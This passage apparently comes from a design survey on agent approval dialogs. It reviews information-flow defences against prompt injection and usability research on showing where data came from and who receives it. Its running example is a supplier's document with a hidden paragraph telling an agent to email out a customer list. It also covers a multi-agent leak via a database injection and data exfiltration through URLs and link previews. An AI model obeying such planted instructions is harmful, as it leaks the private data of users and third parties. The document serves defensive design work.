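Some of these failures were by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted action check is meant to stop. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

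These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models also complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers set no rules about who could receive data, so the experiment does not show how often CaMeL would have asked for approval.

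The two designs also differ in how much computation they need. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer's screen. The token overhead was 1.88× for the CaMeL-style planner and 29.6× for the FIDES-style planner, which rereads the full history at every step.

### Planning to reduce approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that completion rates alone make labels look worse than they are. The benchmarks count a blocked action as a failure, although a real system could ask the user for approval. They also give agents without labels credit for tasks on which a real product would have asked for approval several times. The researchers therefore counted the approvals each agent would need on the tasks it completed.

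With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed a total of 48.2 approvals across AgentDojo, averaged over five runs. Adding labels and asking only when a check failed reduced this to 32.4 without lowering the completion rate. FIDES needed 18.8 approvals.

The team then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the model the labels and rules so it can take them into account when planning. Before opening untrusted data, the model has to state why it needs the contents and which tools it will call next. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, while completing slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). That is about one approval for every four completed tasks, compared with one for every two with FIDES.

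PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

However, a user who endorsed the supplier's document would also endorse its hidden paragraph, which they might not be able to see. PRUDENTIA lets an agent send data if either check passes, so the agent could send the customer list without asking the user again. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for confidentiality labels, because whether to release private information depends on the situation. For the same reason, personal data should have to pass the permitted flow check even after an endorsement.

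### Tracking what commands do

Shell commands are harder to label because their text may not reveal which files they will read or change. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) solves this by watching the command run. It records every file the command opens and every server the command contacts. It holds file changes in a separate layer and applies them only if they pass the checks or the user approves them. It cannot take back a network request, so it blocks any that fail the checks and lets the agent ask for permission to try again. It also stores labels with the files, so a summary of an untrusted document is still untrusted when the agent opens it in a later session.

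The team compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. Both used GPT-6.2 Sol.

| Tasks | System | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and research work | Permissive sandbox | 6.7 | 96.1% |
| Office and research work | FLOWSH | 1.2 | 88.2% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | Permissive sandbox | 9.7 | 77.5% |
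| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | FLOWSH | 0.4 | 67.8% |

In the office and research work, only tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data triggered approval requests. When the team added attacks, the attack triggered the first request in 39 of 45 runs, so in those runs a user would not have already clicked through harmless requests.

But the experiment used a simulated approver that always answered correctly. If real users missed as many dangerous requests as Anthropic's testers did, most of the attacks would still have gone through. A prompt that shows where the data came from might help people catch more dangerous requests, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

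### When everything becomes untrusted

Combining labels can only add sources and remove readers, so labels become more restrictive as a task goes on. Researchers call this label creep. In the running example, suppose the agent opens `customers.csv` to check how the firm spells the supplier's name. From then on, the user is the only permitted reader of anything the agent writes, so even the payment reply needs approval. If this happens in most tasks, the user again has to approve everything, and every dialog shows the same warning.

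Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread of sensitive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of 5 to 20 agents and measured the share of tool calls that ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because fewer messages passed through an intermediary. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, as did adding more agents, although adding agents could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the spread. The simulation did not use language models, so it shows how labels move but not how many real tasks would fail.

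The alternative is to remove unnecessary labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information the output carries from each input. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, examine a model's attention, the internal weights that control how much it draws on each part of its input. In calls to models from real programs, they found that 12–14% of inputs did not affect the output. When they set their tool to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it removed 44–66% of those that did not. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels.

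A mistake by such a tool would be hard for the user to notice. If the tool wrongly marked the supplier's document as having no influence, the dialog would omit the document or never appear.

### Influence without copied text

An untrusted source can influence an action without supplying any of the action's text. Suppose the supplier's document asks for "your customer list" and the agent finds `customers.csv` in the firm's own folder. A tool that looks only for copied text would trace the file name to the firm, even though the decision to send the file came from the document. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes the general point that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content. Labelling the agent's whole context catches this case, because the decision inherits the document's label.

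Confidential information can also leak by influencing what the agent does. If an agent replies at once when the firm has over 400 customers and waits a day otherwise, the timing reveals information from the file that isn't in the email. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent these leaks. They consider a stricter rule impractical because it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

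*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well FIDES tracks such influence. FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases where untrusted data had affected the agent's choices, and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where no untrusted data had reached the action. A rival tool, NeuroTaint, missed three and raised one false alarm, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduced NeuroTaint. A dialog should therefore not claim that an action is free of untrusted influence just because the tracker found none.

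### Lost and missing labels

Labels can disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the system to send a coworker a summary of the applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent treated the database contents as untrusted, but pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A dialog based on that agent's records would have named the user as the source of the instruction. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels on the data.

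Tools without labels cause a similar problem. When Microsoft announced the release of its version of FIDES in May 2026, it warned that if a developer forgot to label a tool, the system would treat it as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation now says that unlabelled tool output is untrusted and public by default, and describes this as safe. The new default is safer against prompt injection, but not against leaks. If the tool that opens `customers.csv` has no label, the system treats the customer list as public, and permitted flow lets it go to anyone. An example configuration for FLOWSH has a better default, which treats an unlabelled file as untrusted and lets only the user read it.

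Users can rarely correct such mistakes. In the label-based systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, people could often label their own requests but not outside data or tools.

If FLOWSH fails to record which file a command opened, it assumes that the command could have read any file and applies the most restrictive label. That is the right assumption for the check, but the dialog should not present it as a finding. Users could take "From an untrusted source" to mean that the source has been identified, and an empty field to mean that there is nothing to report. If the agent took an address from old, unlabelled notes, the dialog should say "Source of this address: unknown".

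## Showing which parts came from an untrusted origin

Once the system has traced the recipient's address to the supplier's document, the designer has to decide where in the dialog to show this. The dialog can mark the whole action, one argument such as the address, the message content, or the instruction that led to the step.

| What the mark applies to | Possible wording for the customer list | What the user learns |
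|---|---|---|
| Whole action | "This action involves untrusted content" | Something outside the firm played some part |
| Recipient's address | "This address came from a document attached to the supplier's email, not from you" | Somebody else supplied the recipient, and where |
| Content | "`customers.csv` is your firm's own file" | No outsider wrote the data |
| Instruction | "The agent chose this file after reading the supplier's document" | The idea may have come from the document |

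The mark on the whole action is accurate but barely helps the user decide. The agent read the supplier's document before it wrote either email, so the same mark would appear on the harmless payment reply. A user would either take the mark seriously and refuse both emails, or have learned to ignore it and approve both.

Users can tell the two emails apart by the mark on the address, because the payment reply goes to an address the firm already uses. They don't need any knowledge of security to check the mark, since they can compare "not from you" with their memory of what they asked for. If they are still unsure, they know which document to ask the supplier about.

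Naming the document may also change how users think about the request. Li and colleagues argue that people are wary of an unsolicited email but judge an agent's work by asking "Is this done?" instead of "Is this safe?". A mark showing that the address came from an outside document could make users as wary as if a stranger had written to them directly, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

For the customer list, a mark on the content adds little and might even reassure the user. The mark matters more when the agent passes on something an outsider wrote. If the agent forwards the supplier's new bank details to a colleague who makes payments, the account number is dangerous even though the recipient is trustworthy.

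The instruction is the hardest part to mark accurately. Software can record that the agent chose the file after reading the document, but not that the document caused the choice. The dialog would show the same line if the user had asked for the customer list and the agent had merely opened the document first. A system like CaMeL, which plans from the user's request alone, can mark the instruction more accurately because it can record which steps were in the plan before the agent read anything else.

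### Whether people use signs of identity

Browsers have long displayed signs of who runs a website, and people make little use of them. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson et al., 2019) studied the company name that Chrome then displayed beside a site's address if the site's owner had proved its legal identity to a certificate authority. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from 1% of its users and kept it for a control group of the same size. Each group had millions of people.

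Hiding the name imitated an attack in which a fake site looks perfect but lacks the company's certificate. If people relied on the name, they should have hesitated when it was missing, but they submitted forms on 43.49% of visits without it and 43.45% with it. They were also about as willing to let Chrome fill in their credit card details in either case. The data could not show subtler caution, such as entering a throwaway password.

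People evidently don't notice when a familiar reassurance is missing. If a dialog puts a "verified" badge on trusted addresses and nothing on the address from the document, it depends on users noticing the missing badge. The designer should mark the doubtful address instead.

People can overlook a small sign even when the information it shows is wrong. In surveys of 1,242 people, Thompson and colleagues showed login pages for PayPal or HSBC, some with a false country code beside the company name. At most 8% of any group mentioned that the code was odd. One participant noticed "MX" on the PayPal page and thought it "seems legit". An agent's dialog should therefore show where content came from with a phrase that explains itself, not a code or a small icon.

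Attackers could also exploit the company names. One researcher registered a company called "Identity Verified" and obtained a certificate for it, so a browser would have displayed those words as the site's confirmed owner. Another registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments company. An agent's dialog has the same problem when it prints a document's title or a sender's display name, because an attacker can name a file "Approved by your manager.pdf". The system should describe the source in its own words, such as "a document attached to an email", and quote any name that an outsider chose.

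### Reading an address

The address identifies a site, but only to people who know how to read it. The registrable domain, which is the name an organisation registers, shows who controls the site. In `accounts.google.com` it is `google.com`. Anyone who owns a domain can put other names in front of it, so `accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com` belongs to `tinyurl.com`.

Thompson and colleagues showed that last address above a copy of Google's login page to 1,180 people in the United States. They tested Chrome's usual address bar and six versions that emphasised the registrable domain. When asked which website it was, 85% of participants answered Google and 13% gave the right answer. None of the designs, including one that displayed only `tinyurl.com` at the left of the bar, made people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

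Most people who felt comfortable said it was because the page looked familiar. An agent's dialog has no page, but it may contain a fluent explanation from the agent, which could distract people from the address in the same way.

People also misread addresses when they see nothing else. Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020), in *What is this URL's Destination?*, asked 1,929 people where 23 web addresses would lead. Twelve of the addresses combined an organisation's name with a filler word. Participants got an average of 5.2 out of 6 right when the organisation's name was in the domain, as in `profile.facebook.com`, and 1.2 out of 6 when it came before the domain, as in `facebook.profile.com`.

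About a third of participants always chose the named organisation, wherever its name appeared, and only 8.3% always read the domain correctly. The most technically active group did slightly better, but still misread about three quarters of addresses like `facebook.profile.com`. The participants came from websites for paid online tasks, so they probably had more practice with web addresses than most office workers.

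Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, found a similar pattern among 94 people, who correctly identified 93% of real addresses but only 40% of deceptive ones. They were right about 69.8% of addresses with misspelled names, but only 31.1% of those with a familiar name placed in front of the real domain. Nearly all were confident they knew how to read a web address, so few would think to ask for help.

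Some participants saw the addresses with aids that browsers use, including darker text for the site's full host name. They identified 61.1% of all addresses, while participants without the aids identified 56.1%. The difference was statistically significant but small. Reynolds and colleagues tested several aids together, so the darker text may account for only part of the difference.

Explaining an address in words seems to work better than highlighting its domain. *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible* (Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea, 2021) compared domain highlighting with reports that explained an address's features. The 153 participants judged safety correctly 65% of the time with highlighting, 83% with a summary and 93% with the full report. However, their task was to judge addresses, and a busy user might skip the summary too.

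*URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) helps explain why highlighting achieves so little. It identifies three difficulties: people don't look at the address, don't understand its structure, and can't tell whether it leads where they expect. Highlighting may help with the first and perhaps the second, but it can't show the user at the small firm whether the supplier uses that domain.

A dialog should still highlight the registrable domain, because this takes little space and may help slightly. In an email address, that domain is at the end of the part after the @ sign, so `orders@supplier.com.example.net` belongs to whoever controls `example.net`. But the domain doesn't identify who is using an address at a public email service, where anyone can open an account. A plain statement such as "Your firm has never written to this address" is useful in both cases.

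### Labels on email from outside

Many organisations label outside email "[EXTERNAL]", which is much like marking an action as untrusted. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, tested such labels in a large German university hospital. They sent simulated phishing emails about a cafeteria voucher to 7,044 accounts, split at random into twelve groups of 587. In the group with no label or warning, 16.5% typed something into the fake login page and clicked "Login". The table shows how much lower this rate was in other groups.

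| What staff saw | Reduction in logins | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| "[EXTERNAL]" in the subject line | 17% | No |
| "[EXTERNAL]" in the sender field | 24% | No |
| Banner in the email marking it as external | 53% | Yes |
| All three external labels | 58% | Yes |
| Plain-text phishing warning in the email | 80% | Yes |
| Colored phishing warning, with the sender's name replaced by "untrustworthy sender address" | 94% | Yes |
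| Warning page after clicking, with the address highlighted | 44% | Yes |

The short tag had little effect, perhaps because the hospital had not taught staff what it meant. The banner gave more context. In an earlier round with the same staff, changing the sender's address from external to internal made no measurable difference. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that people may ignore the part of an address after the @ sign.

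The phishing warnings did best, but an agent's designer usually can't copy them. In the experiment, every email with a warning was a simulated attack. A designer can tell from an agent's records that an address came from an outside document, but not that the document is malicious. An origin mark is therefore closer to the external banner, and a 53% reduction probably overestimates its effect. Staff saw each design on a single phishing email, and the experiment put no banners on legitimate mail. Tolsdorf and colleagues expect repeated exposure and false alarms to weaken the effect.

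### When nearly everything is untrusted

Origin marks could appear so often that users ignore them, because agents spend much of their time reading web pages and outside email. ISACA's *Being Warned* describes an organisation where roughly 95% of emails carried a warning banner. At another, a security professional said that staff "pretty much ignore it after a while". These are a practitioner's anecdotes, but they fit research on habituation.

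Even someone who never tired of the banners would learn little from them. If every attack carries the mark, then:

chance that a marked action is an attack = overall chance of an attack ÷ share of actions with the mark

Suppose one action in 1,000 is an attack, and every attack is marked as having an untrusted origin. If 95% of all actions carry the mark, seeing it raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to only about 0.105%, which gives the user no reason to act differently. The chance rises to 2% if only 5% of actions are marked.

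In an office where the agent answers outside email all day, a warning that it has read outside text would appear on most dialogs. This is a strong argument for marking only addresses that neither the user nor the firm's past correspondence supplied. Most payment replies would then be unmarked.

But the calculation assumes that every attack is still marked, which is less likely under a narrower rule. An attacker could first send the firm a harmless question, get a reply, and so become part of its past correspondence. To prevent this, the system could require more than one earlier message, or keep the mark whenever the agent sends personal data to someone who has never received any. A narrow rule for the address would also leave the bank details in the earlier example unmarked, so payment details need a separate rule.

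Labeling unknown sources matters more when a dialog marks only exceptions, and "Source unknown" should be as prominent as the name of an outside source. The Chrome experiment indirectly supports this, since people who overlooked a missing company name would probably also overlook an empty field. If most requests show "unknown", designers should improve the records rather than hide the word, which would only conceal the problem.

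### Familiar names and accidental endorsements

An accurate mark can also make a dangerous request look safer. The user knows the supplier and expects to discuss a payment, so they may take "Source: your supplier" as a reason to approve. But the supplier might have forwarded a document without reading it or lost control of its email account. A familiar name can easily dominate a judgement, as it did for the people who saw `facebook.profile.com` and chose Facebook.

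The mark should therefore name both the document and the email that carried it, without implying that the supplier endorses the text. "From a document attached to the supplier's email. We can't confirm who wrote it" is longer than "From: supplier", but it tells the user why recognizing the sender isn't enough to trust the text. None of these studies compared the two wordings.

Users can also mistake a neutral mark for a sign of approval. Browsers show a padlock or "https" when the connection to a site is encrypted, but an attacker's site can use encryption too. When Reynolds and colleagues asked people how they decide whether a link is safe, 28.7% mentioned "https", and one explained that "the s stands for secure for me". Users could similarly take "Origin checked" to mean that the system had checked the request and found it harmless. More generally, visible safeguards can increase trust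 in an agent, as they did for some participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings about suspicious identities over passive signs that everything is fine. This suggests that an agent's dialog should avoid shields, ticks and green text, and use words that distinguish the source from the user, such as "not from you". But the designer can't make every outside source look alarming, because most outside addresses are harmless.

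### Where to put the mark

The mark should be beside the value it describes, because phishing warnings worked better next to a suspicious link than at the top of the email. A general banner in an agent's dialog would leave the user to work out whether the problem was the address, the file or the wording of the message. However, Tolsdorf and colleagues' results are a reason not to shorten the mark to a tag, since their short tag did worse than the banner even though it was beside the sender's name. A full phrase next to the address would combine the better position with the better explanation, but none of these experiments tested that combination in an agent's dialog.

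The mark's position also matters for people who can't see the screen well. In *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sharevski and Zeidieh (2024) studied 21 people using their own email and devices, and found that they tended to miss visual banners or not use them. A colored outline around the address would not help someone who uses a screen reader. If the mark is text directly after the address, the screen reader can read both aloud together.

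### What products and prototypes display

Chrome's agent tracks origins, but *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) does not describe any mark in the agent's confirmations that shows where a value or an instruction came from. Parker describes one list of websites the agent may read and another of those where it may also click or type. The first version tracked only the second list. The user can watch a work log of the agent's steps, and the agent is meant to stop for confirmation before purchases, payments, messages and certain other sensitive steps.

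A list of permitted sites would not be enough to show which parts of a proposed action came from an untrusted origin. The dialog could use it to display a line such as "The agent has read these three sites", but not to trace a particular address to the page it came from.

Chrome also asks the user to review a plan before the agent starts. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to check that the agent has understood their prompt, the page and their personal information. It also warns that the agent will choose which sites to use and may share personal information with them. Reviewing the plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding, but the plan can't reveal an instruction on a page the agent hasn't opened yet.

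Microsoft's experimental approval prompt has a single "untrusted" label, which works like a mark on the whole action. Other products had not gone further by the spring of 2026, when Wang and colleagues found no trust labels for users in any of the 21 systems they examined.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a prototype browser whose confirmation card shows the recipient, amount or file in the pending action and whether these details came from the user's instruction or a web page. In 24 test scenarios, attacks succeeded at least 68% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. But a program simulated the user, so the result shows only that the whole design can stop these attacks if somebody reads the card and responds correctly. The card also differs from an ordinary prompt in several other ways, so the test doesn't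 isolate the effect of showing the origin.

There is good evidence that people misread addresses and overlook missing reassurances, which gives designers sound reasons to state the source in words. But none of these studies tested the same agent dialog with and without an origin mark, so it is still unknown how many more users would refuse to send the customer list if the dialog stated the source.

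## Showing who would receive which data

A mark beside the recipient's address can show the user that somebody else supplied it. The user also needs to know what data is about to leave the firm, such as 412 customers' phone numbers, and who could then read it. These facts make up the disclosure scope, which a designer can divide into six fields.

### Six fields

The table fills in the fields for the customer list and for the harmless payment reply.

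| Field | Customer list | Payment reply |
|---|---|---|
| Data items | Names and phone numbers, from `customers.csv` | The date on which the firm will pay |
| People the data concern | 412 customers | None |
| Direct recipient | An address the firm has never written to | The supplier, at its usual address |
| Others who gain access | Anyone who can open that mailbox, and anyone they forward the file to | The supplier's staff |
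| Duration | No limit | No limit |
| Can the user undo it? | No | No |

Software can fill in most of these details without a language model. The file's column headings give the data items, its rows give the number of customers, and the tool call contains the recipient's address. The other people who gain access are harder to list. A mail program can't determine how many people read a shared mailbox. A storage service can list the members of a shared folder, but the agent's software has to request the list. If the agent uses an outside company's tool, for instance to translate a letter, that company also receives the letter.

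A recipient's access to data and its copies of that data can end at different times. Google lets users in some cases give an app a single copy of their data, or access to it for 30 or 180 days. Google also explains that the app's own retention policy determines how long it stores the data it has fetched. A dialog that says only "for 30 days" could therefore mislead people into thinking that the data will be deleted afterwards. Similarly, removing someone from a shared folder doesn't delete the copies on that person's computer. A dialog could cover both cases by saying, "You can stop sharing later, but you can't recall copies."

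### Why "access to contacts" is too coarse

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the dialog has to show data and recipient together. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms cover five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions of the transfer, such as confidentiality or a contract. Patients expect their doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with their employer, although the subject and the type of information are the same. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) points out that, by this standard, an agent can leak information even without an attacker.

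Here are three things an agent might do with the firm's customer data:

| Flow | Recipient | Subjects | Type | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a number so that the user can call about an order | The user | One customer | Phone number | To serve that customer |
| Send the list to the firm's accountant | The accountant | 412 customers | Names and phone numbers | Under a contract |
| Send the list to the address in the document | Unknown | 412 customers | Names and phone numbers | None |

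The firm sends the information in all three cases. A permission called "access to contacts" would allow all of them because it specifies only the type of information, so a user who wants the first has to accept the third as well.

The theory doesn't settle every case, because people disagree about the norms. Zhang and colleagues asked people to write messages in six situations, using a test set in which researchers had already labeled some information as sensitive under general norms. People who played a book editor included 23% of the labeled items in their posts, but by their own later ratings of what was harmful, they had leaked only 2%. Across the whole study, 64 of the 300 participants objected to information that nobody had labeled. A dialog should therefore present the facts of a data flow and let the user judge it, unless the system has a clear rule to apply.

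When the data concern other people, though, the user may not be the best judge. Participants tended to rate other people's information as less harmful to disclose than their own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that wider social norms should take precedence over one person's preferences in such cases. In the running example, the firm could forbid agents to send any customer data to unknown addresses. If it leaves the decision to an employee, the dialog should state how many customers' data would be sent, because the employee has less reason to worry about the customers' phone numbers than the customers do.

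### What affects people's decisions to share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how people decide which data an agent may use. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about tasks such as booking a flight. For each piece of data a tool requested, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it.

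How often people chose "always share" varied widely with the subject of the task and the tool. They chose it for 55.6% of the data in entertainment tasks and 22.2% in finance tasks. In travel tasks, they chose it for 43.9% of the data involving a calendar but 17.8% of the data involving a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. People also protected sensitive data more, withholding Social Security numbers about 46% of the time even though the task required them. Older participants chose "always share" less often, and people who were more familiar with AI shared more.

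Five of the 20 questions included data that the task did not need. On those questions, 78.8% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68.0% on the other 15. The difference is more convincing because participants had fewer chances to choose "never share" on the five questions. Fewer participants chose "always share" at least once (74.4% against 82.8%), but that may be because there were fewer questions.

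Participants still shared many unnecessary items. Wu and colleagues had also asked them which data they thought each task required. Participants shared 78% of the unnecessary items they mistakenly thought were needed, and 38% of those they correctly saw were not. They did so even though the researchers had made them more cautious by asking about their privacy concerns beforehand and warning them on every question that the agent might collect too much. A dialog could help users who misjudge what a task needs by pointing out that their request did not mention a customer list, though the study did not test such a line.

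Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict people's choices from their earlier answers and those of similar people. Its overall accuracy was 85.1%, rising to 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. Without a person's earlier answers, its accuracy was 66.9%. Adding their answers from one to four tasks raised this by 10.8 percentage points.

These figures overstate how well the model did. The test used only the "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the two "this time" options, which people had chosen in more than half of their decisions about data that a task needed. Of the answers used, 69% were "always", so a program that shared everything would have scored 69%. The model would also have shared 15.2% of the items that people had said never to share. It did worst on some of the most sensitive data, with an accuracy of 59.1% for payment details, mainly because it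 withheld details that people would have shared.

Such a model could reduce the number of routine questions, and Wu and colleagues suggest leaving uncertain cases to the user. But it would not protect the customer list well, because it uses the task, the tool and the type of data, but not the recipient. The email tool is the same whoever the recipient is, so the model would treat sending the list to the accountant the same as sending it to the stranger.

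### Why showing the whole message is not enough

Wu's study showed participants each piece of data as a separate item. Someone checking an email written by an agent usually sees a finished message, in which the sensitive information may be half a sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people notice sensitive information in such messages.

The study's 300 participants, all in the United States, first wrote their own message. Some replied to their mother's question about work, for example, and others helped a friend who was applying for a job. Participants then read an agent's version, which always included sensitive information, such as their employer's confidential plans or another applicant's traumatic experience. They said whether they preferred their own message, preferred the agent's, or found both good. The researchers brought up privacy only after participants had answered. They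 listed each sensitive item separately, along with the recipient and the people affected, and asked how harmful it would be to disclose it.

On average, people disclosed 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful in their own messages, and 55.0% in the messages they accepted. The second figure counts "both good" as accepting the agent's version, on the grounds that an agent's proposal goes ahead unless the user objects. It drops to 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's version counts.

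People often liked the agent's messages partly because of the leaked details. In one group of 64 people who had mostly kept harmful information out of their own messages, everyone accepted the agent's version, and more than half praised its level of detail. Only 85 participants (28.3%) rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. Another 60 rejected it for other reasons, typically because it didn't sound like them. This protected their privacy by accident, and an agent that imitated their style better would remove that protection.

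The share of participants who mentioned privacy concerns about the agent rose from 15.3% to 36.7% after the researchers listed the sensitive items. This suggests that a dialog should list sensitive items separately from the message, beside the recipient, for example "Tells your mother about your employer's confidential plans". But participants saw the list only after they had chosen, so the study can't show how many would have chosen differently if they had seen it first. Asking people how harmful a disclosure is may also make it seem worse to them. The results also don't show how often agents leak, because the researchers picked agent messages that leaked every labeled item, all from models that are now old.

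With the customer list, reading the message would help even less. The covering email might contain nothing but "Please find the file attached".

### What people believe they have granted

An agent often receives access to an entire account before it handles any messages. The user typically grants this access on a consent screen, like those for "Sign in with Google" or connecting a calendar app. The screen lists permissions, and if the user accepts them, the app receives a token, a piece of text that lets it use the account without the password. Research on these screens gives an idea of how well people understand data sharing that continues after they accept.

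*Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 432 Google users. For a second survey, 214 of them installed a browser extension that listed the apps connected to their accounts. Of the 143 who had connected at least one app beyond simple sign-in services, 49% had been unaware that at least one of the apps they were asked about could access their account data, and a third could not remember authorizing at least one of them. The second survey also included 95 people who had said in the first that they had never granted such access or weren't sure, and 52 of them had granted it.

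People also misjudge how long access lasts. Several participants had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it could still use their account. Four in five rarely or never reviewed which apps had access. *Helping John to Make Informed Decisions on Using Social Login* (Karegar, Gerber and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study by Bauer and colleagues in which 38% of participants wrongly believed that a website could fetch their information only once, and 84% did not know that they could change their decision later. A consent screen for an agent should therefore state how long access lasts and where the user can end it.

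Broad wording hides what people are granting. In *Cognitive Disconnect*, Robinson and Bonneau (2014) examined Facebook's sign-in screens. The phrase "post to Facebook for you" stood for eight permissions, including uploading photos and videos and updating the user's status, and a site that requested one of them received all eight. Facebook told the researchers that the broader set was easier for users to understand. In the researchers' surveys, however, people generally did not understand the full range of what a site could post, although they recognized the specific permissions to read data 79.7% of the time.

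People used a site's purpose to guess what it could do. They were much more likely to realize that a site could upload photos if it was a photo-sharing site. A user might similarly assume that an agent connected "to answer email" can read only email, even if the permission also covers the firm's stored files.

Changing the layout of a familiar dialog may not help. *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!* describes a laboratory experiment that varied the layout of Facebook's sign-in dialog, the amount of information requested and the trustworthiness of the website. None of these changes had an observable effect, probably because participants did not read the dialogs. Yet 88% of participants broadly understood which data the site would collect, apparently because they already knew how Facebook's sign-in worked. Such prior knowledge is less useful with an agent, because the data and the recipient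 can differ every time.

Comparing the data each option would share can lead people to change their choice. In *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*, Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023) asked 200 people how they would log in to one of four websites, then showed them which data the site would receive under each option. Of these, 56 people (28%) then changed their choice, 48 of them to an option that revealed less. On the shopping site Rakuten, where signing in with Google would have given the site access to personal email, the number choosing Google fell from 25 to 10 out of 50.

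Participants did not log in, and they may have taken the repeated question as a hint to change their answer. The second question also offered new choices, such as hiding their email address from the site, which 30 people chose. Still, the result suggests that people make better use of facts about a disclosure when they are also offered a less revealing option. For the supplier's email, that option is to send the reply without the attachment.

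### Consent screens for connected tools

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, has rules for some of these screens. They apply when a server passes an agent's requests on to another company's service. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) requires the server's consent page to name the program requesting access, list the specific permissions it requests, and show the address that will receive the tokens. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires the screen where the user authorizes a program to display that address's hostname clearly.

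The address matters because whoever obtains a token can use the account. An attacker can give a program a familiar name, but the tokens still have to go to an address the attacker controls. However, research on web addresses gives little reason to think most users would spot a deceptive hostname, so the screen should also state whether the user has connected to it before.

These rules cover the direct recipient and the types of data, but they don't require showing how many people the data concern, who else could see the data, or how long access lasts. A permission name can also be as coarse as "access to contacts". This is partly unavoidable, because when a user connects a tool, nobody knows which files an agent will later send through it. The consent screen can show what the tool will be able to access, but a later dialog has to show what the agent is about to disclose.

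### Disclosures that do not look like sending

A user who sees "Allow the agent to send an email?" at least knows that something will be sent, but an agent can also disclose data by opening a web page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain data as well as a destination. The hidden paragraph in the supplier's document could include an instruction to load an image from `example.net/logo?c=`, with a customer's name and phone number added at the end. The owner of `example.net` could then read both in the site's records, while the user might see only a logo or nothing at all.

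A link can leak data even if the agent never opens it. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any link that someone posts to display a preview. If an agent posts a link containing private data in a team's channel, this fetch sends the data to the linked site's owner. A dialog that named only the channel's members as recipients would leave out that owner. Developers can prevent this leak by turning off previews for the agent's messages.

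OpenAI's agents can open a link automatically only if the exact address already appears in an index of public web pages, which OpenAI compiles without access to users' conversations. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning headed "Check this link is safe", which displays the address and explains that the link may share data from the conversation with another site. OpenAI also considered allowing links only to well-known websites, but decided against it because a trusted site can redirect the agent to another one, and a strict list would cause so many false alarms that people might learn to click through them.

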